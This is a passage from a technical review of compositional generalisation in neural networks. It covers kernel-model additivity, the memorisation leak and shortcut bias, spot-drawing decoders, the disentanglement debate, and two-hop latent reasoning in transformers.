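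High lexical scores from pretrained models also call for some caution. Llama's pretraining text surely includes sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, so the pairing is not new to it. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that pretrained models' accuracy dropped drastically when researchers replaced the words with ones that did not occur in pretraining, while models without pretraining did not suffer. Earlier exposure to the pairings could explain the drop. It could also occur because the model has to learn each unfamiliar word's vector from the benchmark's few examples, as with the single hedgehog sentence.

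Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to coverage. On two other benchmarks, Fu and Liu searched the models' wrong answers for three-symbol sequences that did not belong in the correct answer. In the fine-tuned models' errors, these sequences tended to be common in the training outputs, more so than in the errors models made after reinforcement learning. A decoder that tends to produce familiar sequences could make such errors even if it received a perfectly structured representation.

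## What a network learns to do with structured inputs

Researchers can test the decoder alone by giving it inputs that are already structured, which rules out errors from the encoder. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) does this mathematically, for a type of model simple enough to analyse exactly. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with networks that draw a spot at given coordinates. In both studies, the decoder could learn its training data and still fail on new combinations. These results also bear on an older dispute about whether disentangled representations, which encode each underlying factor separately, help networks to generalise.

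### Kernel models

A kernel model turns an input x into a list of features φ(x) by a fixed rule and learns only the weights w of a linear readout:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The features can be very rich. Lippl and Stachenfeld mainly consider the features of a neural network with fixed random weights. Gradient descent adjusts only w, starting from zero. Ordinary networks also change their features as they learn, but networks that are very wide or start with large weights change them so little that a kernel model describes them well.

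The same model can be written in another way. Gradient descent from zero only ever adds multiples of the training examples' features to w, so the output is a weighted sum of similarities:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = φ(x) · φ(xᵢ).

Each training example xᵢ has a learned coefficient aᵢ. The kernel K measures how similar the features of two inputs are. A kernel model's output therefore depends on a new input only through that input's similarity to the training inputs.

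Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. In a sentence, a part could be a word in a given position, such as "dogs" as the subject. Real networks often represent some parts as more alike than others. Lippl and Stachenfeld exclude this because a model could use those similarities to guess an answer without combining anything.

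### Why such a model can only add

Suppose that every input has two parts, z₁ and z₂. The similarity between a new input and a training example consists of a fixed baseline, an amount for sharing the first part, an amount for sharing the second, and an extra amount for sharing both. The model adds these amounts up over all its training examples. The amounts for the first part come only from examples that contain it, so their total depends on z₁ and nothing else. The same reasoning applies to the second part and to the pair. Leaving the baseline aside, the output is

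f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

On the training pairs, f₁₂ can correct any difference between f₁ + f₂ and the right answer, so the model can fit any training set, even one with random answers. But no training example shares both parts with a new pair, so for new pairs f₁₂ contributes nothing and the model's output is f₁ + f₂.

Lippl and Stachenfeld prove the result for inputs with any number of parts. The model's output is a sum of one value for each part of the input and one for each conjunction of those parts that occurred in training. They call this property conjunction-wise additivity. For example, the output for a three-part input is the sum of three values if no two of its parts occurred together in training. If one pair did, their conjunction adds a fourth value.

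Some tasks are impossible under this restriction. In transitive equivalence, a learner sees pairs of items, some equivalent and some not, and has to infer the rest: if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Suppose that training also includes D = E, E = F and B ≠ E. Four new pairs now have definite answers. A and C are equivalent, and so are D and F, but A and F are not, and neither are D and C. If a positive output means "equivalent" and a negative one means "different", the model needs

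f(A, C) + f(D, F) > 0 and f(A, F) + f(D, C) < 0.

On new pairs, though, both sums equal f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F). To get all four pairs right, this sum would have to be both positive and negative, so the model gets at least one pair wrong, whatever values it has learned.

Transitive ordering (if A > B and B > C, then A > C) looks similar but causes no such difficulty. The model can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other, so its output is a sum of two values that each depend on one item. Naming the subject of "dogs chase cats" is easier still, because the answer depends on only one part of the sentence. The theorem does not imply that a decoder will fail at this, and one that does fail must have learned the wrong values.

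### The memorisation leak

A model can learn the wrong values even on a task that only requires addition. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each item has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the model has to output the sum of two items' values. It trains on the 17 pairs that include the item worth 0 and is tested on the other 64.

The model's performance depends on how strongly its features encode each part and the pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call these strengths saliences and express them as shares that add up to 1. If each of the two parts has a share of S, the pair has 1 − 2S.

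For the training pair "0 and 3", the correct answer is 3. The item worth 0 contributes nothing because the values of its partners average out to zero, so the weights for the item "3" and for the pair "0 and 3" must together produce the answer. Gradient descent raises both at once, in proportion to their shares of 0.4 and 0.2, until the item contributes 2 and the pair contributes 1, which gives the correct training answer. But for the new pair "3 and 4", the items contribute 2 and 2.67 and the pair contributes nothing, so the model outputs 4.67 instead of 7.

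Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorisation leak. The model has learned the right rule, but part of each answer comes from weights specific to particular training pairs, which don't help with new pairs.

More varied training reduces the leak. Suppose that the training set contains every pair with at least one of four items, worth −2, −1, 1 and 2. The item "3" now occurs with four partners in each position. All four examples adjust the weight for the item, but each pair's weight gets only one adjustment. The item's contribution is now to the pair's as 4 × 0.4 is to 0.2, and the output for "3 and 4" rises to 6.22. In general, if p items occur with every partner, the model multiplies the correct sum of a new pair by

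m = pS / (pS + (1 − 2S)) = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

The formula assumes that the hidden values average zero, both over all items and over the p items. It gives these values of m:

| Share of each part (S) | Share of the pair | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

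Nothing else affects m. It does not matter whether the new values lie between the p training values or beyond them, although people usually expect values beyond them to be harder.

The leak shrinks every new answer by the same factor, so some tests would not detect it. For example, a model that only has to decide whether the sum is positive would still be right every time, though with a smaller margin for noise.

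One remedy is to use a linear readout of separately encoded parts, which has no features for pairs (S = 0.5) and adds perfectly. However, it can't learn even the training data for tasks such as equivalence, in which the answer depends on a combination of parts. Nonlinear layers make these tasks learnable by creating features for conjunctions, but deeper random networks encode the full conjunction more strongly. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that with ReLU units, the most common kind, the full conjunction's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows without limit, which effectively makes the network a lookup table even though its input is perfectly structured.

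### Shortcuts in the training data

The leak makes answers too small, but a second fault, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call shortcut bias, can make every new answer wrong. They demonstrate it with a task in which each input has a context and two features. Each feature has six possible values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The first feature determines the answer in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2.

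A conjunction-wise additive model can solve this task because it needs a value only for each conjunction of a context with the feature that matters there, and all of these occur in training. The test consists of new combinations of the two features.

In the hardest version, training omits all nine combinations in which the first feature stands for category 2 and the second for category 1. Of the 27 combinations left in context 1, 18 have the answer "category 1", and of the 27 left in context 2, 18 have the answer "category 2". A model can therefore get two thirds of the training data right from the context alone and memorise the rest. This shortcut fails on every omitted combination, because the answer there is always category 2 in context 1 and category 1 in context 2.

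Gradient descent from zero favours the shortcut because it finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and a single weight for the context serves many examples at once. Whether the shortcut wins depends on the representation and on how many combinations are missing:

| Combinations missing per context (of 36) | Training data that context alone predicts | Kernel models on the missing combinations |
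|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | Right, unless features for two-part conjunctions are very weak |
| 4 | 56% | Right, unless features for two-part conjunctions are very weak |
| 9 | 67% | Right only if those features are strong compared with the ones for single parts |

Each kernel model got either all or none of the missing combinations right. A small change in the number of layers or the type of unit could switch a model from one outcome to the other without affecting its training score. The hypothetical decoder that names cats as the chasers whenever they are present has learned the same kind of shortcut.

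### From kernel models to deep networks

To see whether ordinary networks behave similarly, Lippl and Stachenfeld built both tasks out of images, with handwritten digits or small photographs as the parts. They randomly assigned the hidden values and categories to the kinds of image. They trained convolutional networks on the digits, and residual networks and Vision Transformers (two more recent designs for processing images) on the photographs. All these networks could change their features during training.

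An additive formula predicted the networks' answers to new combinations very well, although the networks could in principle have computed something quite different. On the addition task, the answers were too small by a roughly constant factor, most clearly in the convolutional networks. The factor was closer to 1 when more items appeared with every partner in training, as the theory predicts, and when the two images were further apart. Distance mattered because digits that were close together produced stronger features for the pair in the convolutional networks. Vision Transformers showed this effect only slightly. As predicted, the answers did not differ systematically between new values that lay within the range of the training values and those that lay outside it, except that with p = 4 the answers shrank more when some of the new values lay outside.

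On the context task, all three kinds of network did better than chance when one or four combinations were missing per context, and worse than chance when nine were missing. Performance below chance is good evidence of a shortcut, since a network that had merely failed to learn the rule would be right about half the time.

The agreement is only qualitative. A higher initial S went with less shrinkage, but the amount did not match the formula. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that S changed substantially in the convolutional networks during training, so these networks were not kernel models. Their theory also covers only inputs with a fixed number of parts, and they did not test it on language models.

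Networks that learn their own features can also escape some of the restrictions. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small ReLU networks from tiny initial weights, which forces the features to change. These networks solved transitive equivalence. Training favoured using few hidden units, so a unit that responded to "A and B" also came to respond to "B and C", and then to "A and C", even though that pair was not in the training data. On the addition task, the networks gave exact answers for sums of values that lay between the training values, where a kernel model would still shrink its answers. However, they also learned the shortcut when nine combinations were missing.

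### Drawing a spot at unseen coordinates

Liang and colleagues made the errors visible by training a convolutional network to draw a blurred spot on a 28 × 28 pixel image. The network's only inputs are the spot's horizontal position x and vertical position y, each encoded by its own units. The training images include every value of x and every value of y, but no spot in a central region of the image.

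The networks could draw spots just inside this region, where the spots overlapped with familiar ones. Further in, the networks drew several spots instead of one. Changing how the input encoded the coordinates did not help, and neither did replacing the convolutional layers with fully connected ones.

The extra spots were not in random places. They lay in the requested column or the requested row, at positions where the network had drawn spots in training. Liang and colleagues found that the image for an unseen pair of coordinates was approximately the sum of two others:

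image(x, y) ≈ image(x, average of y) + image(average of x, y).

The first image on the right comes from giving the network the correct x and the average of all the training codes for y, and the second from giving it the correct y and the average for x. The network thus used both coordinates correctly, but it did so by retrieving memorised images and overlaying them.

This is roughly what we would expect from the theorem, although these networks are not kernel models. Each pixel is an output, and its brightness depends on x and y jointly. For example, given four unseen spots at (12, 12), (12, 16), (16, 12) and (16, 16), the pixel in column 12 and row 12 should be bright (1) for the first spot and dark (0) for the other three. If its brightness were a sum f₁(x) + f₂(y), the total for the first and last spots would have to equal the total for the middle two. The first total is 1 and the second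 is 0, so no such sum can give the correct brightness for all four spots.

Superposition also occurs when there is nothing to combine. Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it produced a blend of the images at 160 and 200 degrees. So the spots may reflect a general tendency to blend memorised outputs, which includes failed combination as one case.

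The test is also open to a fair objection, similar to the one about "jump" in SCAN. A pixel in the middle of the omitted region is dark in every training image, so "this pixel is always dark" fits the training data as well as the rule the researchers had in mind. The network has to handle a new pair of coordinates and also light up a part of the image it has never lit up before.

### Where the two coordinates mix

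Liang and colleagues also examined how the two coordinates, which are separate in the input, become mixed in later layers. They measured how a layer's activity changes when x increases slightly and how it changes when y does. Each change is a vector. Let gₓₓ and g_yy be the squared lengths of the two vectors and gₓ_y their overlap. The factorisation score is

1 − |gₓ_y| / (gₓₓ + g_yy).

If the two changes are at right angles, the overlap is 0 and the score is 1. If they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6 and the score is 0.7. Two identical changes give 0.5, the lowest possible score.

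The score fell gradually from layer to layer, and so did the accuracy of linear probes for x and y. The layers also stretched and compressed the space of coordinates unevenly, especially in the omitted region. The task requires none of this. In a correct image of a round spot away from the edges, a small shift to the right and a small shift upwards change the pixels in ways that don't overlap, so a perfect output layer would score 1.

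Liang and colleagues conclude that the later layers undo the separation and that this causes the failure. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because factorisation declined gradually, whereas the failure inside the region was nearly complete. In the experiment with the rotated 4, the layers' representations stayed smooth, yet the network still blended memorised images. Memorising may therefore cause the loss of factorisation as much as result from it.

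### Rendering each coordinate as a stripe

Two quite different changes enabled the networks to draw spots in unseen places. In the first, Liang and colleagues changed the architecture. They gave each value of x and each value of y its own grid of numbers, the same size as the image, and built each grid from a few patterns, each the product of a row profile and a column profile. During training, they penalised the use of many patterns and variation within the profiles. The grids for x then developed stripes in one direction and those for y in the other.

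Without the penalties, a network with the same grids had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on unseen ones. Penalising only the number of patterns helped slightly. Penalising only the variation helped a great deal but made spots at familiar positions worse. The two penalties together worked best. With both, the network could draw spots even when the omitted region was a corner of the image, where it had to go beyond the familiar positions instead of filling a gap between them, and where the pixels had been dark throughout training. A suitable constraint can therefore make up for gaps in the training data.

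Stripes work because they turn a combination into a sum. Suppose x = 14 produces a vertical stripe in column 14 and y = 14 produces a horizontal stripe in row 14, each with brightness 1. Their sum has brightness 2 where they cross and 1 elsewhere on the stripes. If the next layer subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero, only the crossing remains. The network needs to learn this step only once to apply it to every pair of coordinates. Liang and colleagues call this forced rendering, because the network has to express each coordinate in pixel space before combining them.

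The second change kept the ordinary architecture but added images of single stripes to the training data. For these images, the input specified one coordinate and marked the other as absent. A network trained only on stripes responded to an unseen pair of coordinates with a plus sign, the sum of two stripes. A network trained on stripes and some spots, all outside the omitted region, learned to draw spots inside the region too. Its early layers contained stripes, and its later layers contained spots.

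The stripes also reduced the amount of data the networks needed. Liang and colleagues counted how many training images it took for the darkest pixel (they print the spots dark on a light background) to be in the right place 90 per cent of the time. For an image N pixels wide, networks trained only on spots needed a number that grew as N³. When stripes were added, about 2N stripes and 7N spots were enough, a total of 252 images for N = 28. Doubling the width of the image therefore multiplies the number needed by eight with spots alone and by two with both. Stripes alone met the criterion with 2N images, but only because a plus sign with its centre in the right place also meets it.

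Unlike spots, stripe images show each coordinate's effect in isolation and light up pixels in the omitted region, which removes the ambiguity about dark pixels. The comparison therefore varies the kind of training data as well as the amount. Liang and colleagues stress that theirs is a toy task. For a photograph or a sentence, it is much less clear what rendering each factor separately in the output space would mean.

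An earlier decoder had already drawn circles almost perfectly in the middle of the image, although its training images had none there. This decoder, described in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019), copies the encoded input to every pixel position, adds the position's coordinates and applies the same operations everywhere. Because every pixel uses the same weights, it cannot easily learn that particular pixels are always dark. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the result with circles, then used images that contained either a triangle or a square and left only the squares in the middle out of training. The same type of decoder failed, although it had been trained on triangles in the middle and squares everywhere else.

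### Does disentanglement help?

These experiments belong to a dispute over the link between disentanglement and compositional generalisation. The dispute began with networks that learn disentangled representations from images, mostly variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. In a perfectly disentangled VAE, one number might give an object's size and another its horizontal position. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link as unclear.

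*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives a probabilistic argument that learning factors separately should help a model generalise to new combinations. Suppose a model has seen elephants and pink things but no pink elephants. If it has learned how often each combination occurs, it gives pink elephants a probability near zero, but if it has learned colour and object separately, it multiplies the probability of pink by the probability of elephant, and the result is positive because both are.

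Early results seemed to support this. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that a model trained on handwritten digits could reconstruct kinds left out of its training, such as thick sevens. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues used the representations of 360 models to train 3,600 networks on visual puzzles similar to those in intelligence tests. Networks given more disentangled representations performed better and learned faster from fewer examples.

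Later studies that varied disentanglement and deliberately left combinations out of training found no such benefit. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained VAEs with different degrees of disentanglement on images of simple shapes. They also trained a decoder that received the true factors as input, as Liang and colleagues did later. All the models could reconstruct images when a single combination of all five factors was missing from training, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner. But when training contained no squares of any size or angle on the right-hand side of the image, all the models failed, regardless of their degree of disentanglement, including the decoder that received the true factors.

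Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, found that disentanglement could even harm compositional generalisation. They trained models on a random tenth of all combinations, froze the representations and fitted simple readouts for each factor using a few labelled examples. The more strongly training encouraged disentanglement, the worse these readouts did on new combinations. Readouts from the layers before or after the disentangled one often did better, and standard measures of disentanglement did not predict how well the readouts generalised.

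Some of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Van Steenkiste and colleagues mainly found that disentanglement speeds up learning, and *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), which repeats one of their experiments, finds this benefit only when there are few training examples. A model could learn faster and still fail on combinations missing from its training data. The study of handwritten digits did not compare more and less disentangled models, as Montero and colleagues pointed out in 2021, so an entangled model might have done just as well.

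Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest another reason. If generalisation depends on the exact strength of different features and on biases in the training data, small differences between experiments could reverse the result. Their theorem strictly applies only to kernel models, but it is also a fairly good fit for two of the patterns Montero and colleagues found.

An additive model has far fewer learned values to add up when training lacks a whole class of combinations than when it lacks only one. If a single combination of five factors is missing, every combination of four of those factors still occurs in training. The model can use the values it has learned for all of these conjunctions, which together nearly determine the image. If every square on the right is missing, the pair "square" and "right" never occurs in training, so the model has no learned value for that pair or for any larger conjunction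 that contains it.

Whether a model generalises also depends on which factors are missing together. In their 2022 study, Montero and colleagues left out certain combinations of floor colour and wall colour, and their models succeeded. The floor and the wall occupy different pixels, so each pixel depends on only one of the two factors, and adding their separate contributions is enough. The models failed on missing combinations of shape and position, which jointly determine the same pixels. They typically drew an object in the correct place but with the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square. An additive decoder might well make this kind of error, since what it adds for the position "right" comes entirely from the other shapes it has seen there.

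The theory explains less about the differences between disentangled models. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 such models and found that their representations only partly had the required structure. Averaged over many versions of a task, the models' answers were roughly additive, but the strength of the features for single parts did not predict which models made larger errors. The theory also does not obviously explain why more pressure to disentangle made Xu and colleagues' readouts worse. A simpler explanation may be that this pressure makes a VAE discard information about the image. Montero and colleagues found in 2021 that stronger pressure generally worsened reconstructions, even of familiar combinations.

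In experiments without perfect inputs, the encoder often fails as well as the decoder. Montero and colleagues looked inside their models in 2022 and found that the encoder had already misplaced unseen combinations, shifting them towards familiar ones. This happened even when they trained encoders directly to report the true factors. Like the decoder, an encoder learns a function from a limited set of examples, so it could acquire similar faults. But its inputs are pixels, which are not compositionally structured in Lippl and Stachenfeld's sense, so their theorem does not cover it.

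## Intermediate results that the next step cannot use

Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's output as its input, and a later layer can fail to use a correct result from an earlier one, just as a decoder can fail on a well-formed representation. Researchers study this with two-step (or two-hop) questions such as "What is the birthday of Zinedine's friend?", which a language model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. If the friend is Thierry, the model has to combine the fact that Thierry is Zinedine's friend with the date of Thierry's birth. Thierry is the bridge entity, and the question doesn't name him. Models often answer separate questions about each fact correctly and still get the combined question wrong, which researchers call the compositionality gap.

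*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes the bridge entity as a value that one step retrieves and the next step uses, together with the next relation, as a key. A network may represent the entity differently in these two roles. For example, the state that makes it output "Thierry" may be quite different from the state it forms when it reads "Thierry".

### Watching the bridge entity form

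Researchers look for the bridge entity with the logit lens, which feeds a state from a middle layer directly into the network's output layer to show which words that state makes most likely. They test whether the network uses the state by patching, which replaces it with a state from another run, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did.

*MicroLens* (2026) applies similar tools to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma's internal representation at "Dallas" contains "Texas". Replacing Texas with California in that representation changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento, so Gemma evidently uses the intermediate result. It answered 55 of 97 such questions about cities correctly. Most of its errors named the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

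The layer at which a bridge entity appears depends partly on the tool. For the Dallas question, a newer kind of lens finds "Texas" from layer 7, but the logit lens finds it only from layer 22.

### Facts that work only as the first step

Nobody knows exactly which combinations of facts appeared in a commercial model's training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, therefore trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. Each fact links an entity and a relation to another entity. For example, "Zinedine, friend" leads to "Thierry". The training data also included two-step examples that combined facts, but only from 95 per cent of the set. The other 5 per cent appeared only on their own.

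The network learned all the facts. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on new two-step questions of four kinds:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Practised in combinations | Practised in combinations | 100 |
| Only seen alone | Practised in combinations | Over 80 |
| Practised in combinations | Only seen alone | Almost 0 |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Almost 0 |

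So a fact that the network has only seen alone can serve as the first step but not the second. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports the same asymmetry.

The first step is easier because the network reads from left to right. Its state after "Zinedine, friend" is the same whether the question ends there or goes on to ask for a birthday, so when the network learns that single fact, it also learns the first half of every two-step question that begins with it. The second step can then use this state if it resembles the states that step has learned to use.

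Zhang and colleagues tested this resemblance by patching. The logit lens showed that the bridge entity is clearly present by layer 5 and that the final answer begins to emerge in layer 6. They replaced the layer-5 state for a bridge entity with a state for the same entity from a different fact, for example Thierry as somebody else's neighbour. Early in training, the swap usually stopped the network from answering correctly. Later, the network began to answer correctly after swaps that used states from practised facts, at about the time it learned to answer new questions about such facts. Swaps that used states from the other facts began to work later still, at about the time the network learned to answer questions that begin with those facts.

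The second step is harder because of where the network looks up facts. Given "Thierry, birthday", the lower layers retrieve the date and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. In a two-step question, the network does not identify Thierry until layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the birthday themselves. They have learned to do this only for facts that occurred as the second step in training, so the network's compositional structure does not extend to other facts.

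Two results support this explanation. For single facts, a fixed linear map predicts the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly, as one would expect if the upper layers only pass the answer on. The same map is much less accurate for two-step questions. Zhang and colleagues also blocked the last three layers from reading the position that holds the entity. This had little effect on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero.

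The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained the last three layers further on the facts that had appeared only on their own in the earlier training, presenting them as pairs of hidden states instead of words. They included no new two-step examples, yet accuracy on the two failing kinds of question improved substantially.

### Wrong layer or wrong form?

This explanation involves two separate problems. The lower layers have already run when the bridge entity appears, and they might not recognise it even if they could run again. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes evidence of this timing problem in pretrained models. Eden Biran and co-workers found that many failures occur because a model identifies the bridge entity too late. They corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers by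 copying states from later layers back into earlier ones, according to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026).

A looped transformer avoids the timing problem by sending its states through the same layers a second time. Zhang and colleagues ran four layers twice instead of using eight different ones. Accuracy rose from almost zero to 97 per cent when only the second fact was unpractised, and to 84 per cent when both were. (In another comparison in the same paper, accuracy with both facts unpractised was about 60 per cent.) With real facts from Wikidata, an online database, the corresponding scores were 79 and 66 per cent.

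Looping also changed how the network represented the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues compared the entity's layer-5 state with its layer-1 state when it appears as a written word. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was −0.003 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one.

The form of an intermediate result can still be slightly wrong after looping. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer learned its training data perfectly but generalised imperfectly to new two-step questions. The bridge entity was readable with the logit lens before the second pass began, but the state did not fully line up with the vector for that word. Replacing the state with that vector improved the results, so the errors came at least partly from the form of the intermediate result, which was correct and available in time.

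Venuto and Venuto kept an ordinary eight-layer transformer and changed only its training data. They presented each individual fact a second time, with a meaningless token that moved the fact to the position it would occupy as the second step. Accuracy on pairs of facts that the network had never seen combined rose from near zero to 100%.

This worked only if the practised facts also appeared in the new format and the training data still contained two-step examples built from them. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the learned procedure to the new format, which the unpractised facts share. Their network dealt with only 200 entities, and in a larger version of the task, reformatting only some of the unpractised facts did not help.

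### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Identity Bridge*, found an even simpler change to the training data. They trained small transformers only on single facts, a → b and b → c, and the networks failed completely on the two-step question from a to c. When Lin and colleagues moved the state produced by the first step to the place where the second step takes b as input, the network still did not produce c.

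They then added trivial examples in which both the input and the correct output are b. After this, the transplanted state led to the right answer, and the networks answered nearly all two-step questions in the simplest dataset. Accuracy was lower in harder datasets, where each starting entity could lead to as many as nine different answers.

To explain the repair, Lin and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each input word adds a fixed amount to the score of every possible output. The numbers below come from a solution they construct in their proof and omit constants that become negligible when there are many entities. The names are added for illustration.

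| Input word | Thierry | Thierry's birthday | Other people | Other birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zinedine | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thierry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| friend | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| birthday | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Sum for "Zinedine, friend, birthday"** | **0.5** | **1** | **−0.5** | **0.5** |

The correct birthday scores highest only because "Zinedine" adds 0.5 to its score, which would otherwise tie with that of every other birthday. No training example links Zinedine to a birthday, so the 0.5 must come from somewhere else.

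This happens because gradient descent tends to find weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be smaller when the rows of a table share a pattern. The single facts require the row for "Zinedine" to give Thierry a high score and the row for "Thierry" to give his birthday a high score. The identity example requires the row for "Thierry" to give Thierry a high score as well. The nuclear norm is then smallest if the rest of the "Zinedine" row is filled in to make it a scaled-down copy of the "Thierry" row, which also raises its score for the birthday.

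Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this model always scores the right answer highest if training includes identity examples and never does otherwise. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result in another simplified setting, where the states for a and b stay almost unrelated unless the training data includes identity examples.

However, the simplified model never computes who the friend is. It links Zinedine directly to the birthday, which Lin and colleagues accept is a shortcut rather than step-by-step reasoning. Harder datasets cause trouble for the same reason. If Zinedine's friend, enemy and neighbour have different birthdays, the word "Zinedine" can make all three more likely, but a sum of separate contributions cannot single out the one that matches the relation. With C possible answers, such a model would be right about one time in C. Transformers with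 very small initial weights did better, and in them the state after the first step moved closer to the state for b.

Venuto and Venuto trained a network on their own, more complex task with identity examples but no two-step examples, and it did not generalise. The method may therefore work only when each entity has few connections.

Lin and colleagues suggest that language models acquire something like an identity bridge by learning to repeat words in ordinary text. They fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, such as who wrote a novel and where the author was born. For questions the fine-tuned models answered correctly, even the nonsensical prompt "the novel was born in the city of" raised the probability of the author's birthplace. This suggests that large models use direct links too.

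### What exposure in pretraining changes

Karmim, Martí and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary English text in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). They trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text also contained two-step statements about one group of these people, the exposed group. The held-out group appeared only in biographies. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on questions about three quarters of the exposed group, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group.

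They tried nine kinds of additional text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of them. "Database format" means facts written as bare triples instead of sentences.

| Additional text about the exposed group | Exposed, single facts | Exposed, two steps | Held-out, single facts | Held-out, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts in database format | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Two-step sentences that name the friend | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
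| Two-step sentences that do not name the friend | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Both kinds, in sentences and database format | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |

No kind of text helped with the held-out group, even when the networks knew nearly all the single facts. Networks six times as large did no better, and a modern architecture similar to Meta's Llama produced the same pattern.

The held-out group was the hardest version of the task because its members had friends and enemies only within the group, so both steps of every question were unpractised. Zhang and colleagues' standard network also scored almost zero when both steps were unpractised, although it did well when only the first fact was.

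The gains for the exposed group may not reflect much reasoning either. The additional text included two-step statements about the same people, so a network could have stored each statement as a separate fact. Statements that named the friend spelled out the reasoning but did not help on their own, and accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1 or 2 per cent throughout. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the networks learned associations specific to each person instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

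*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Real facts may be usable in a second step because they occur in many contexts in pretraining, but the result does not show this directly.

### Does one step really follow the other?

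All these explanations assume that a network first finds the bridge entity and then uses it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question this for pretrained models in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They gave GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B two-, three- and four-step questions about real facts, and read the models' states with Patchscopes, which copies a state into a separate prompt for describing an entity. The description the model then produces reveals what the state contains.

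On four-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last word of the question from layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge entity was readable at the name of the starting entity only from layer 5.6. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the bridge entity should have become readable first. Liu and colleagues call this reversed order layer-order inversion.

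They propose instead that the early layers recall many associated facts at once, including ones that belong to later steps, and that attention in the deeper layers extracts the answer. A model that has stored every fact can then still fail, because the wording of the combined question does not trigger recall of the later facts strongly enough or because the deeper layers do not select the right one. In the questions the models got wrong, later entities were indeed less readable in the early layers.

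Liu and colleagues found no inversion in two-step questions, where Llama 3's bridge entity was readable from layer 4.6 and the answer from layer 10.1. Their results are consistent with the simple picture for two-step questions, on which it is based, and mainly count against extending it to longer chains.

An early answer could also be a guess. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, point out that a model's training data may have contained the starting entity and the answer in the same text, or the model may favour common answers. They therefore exclude questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Pan and colleagues report that performance drops by nearly a factor of three without such shortcuts.

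Liu and colleagues disrupted states to test whether the early signal matters. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than disrupting them at the starting entity. In Llama 3, the stronger model, the starting entity mattered much more. Weaker models may therefore rely more on recalling the answer by association, though two models are not enough to establish a trend.

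### Larger models and written reasoning

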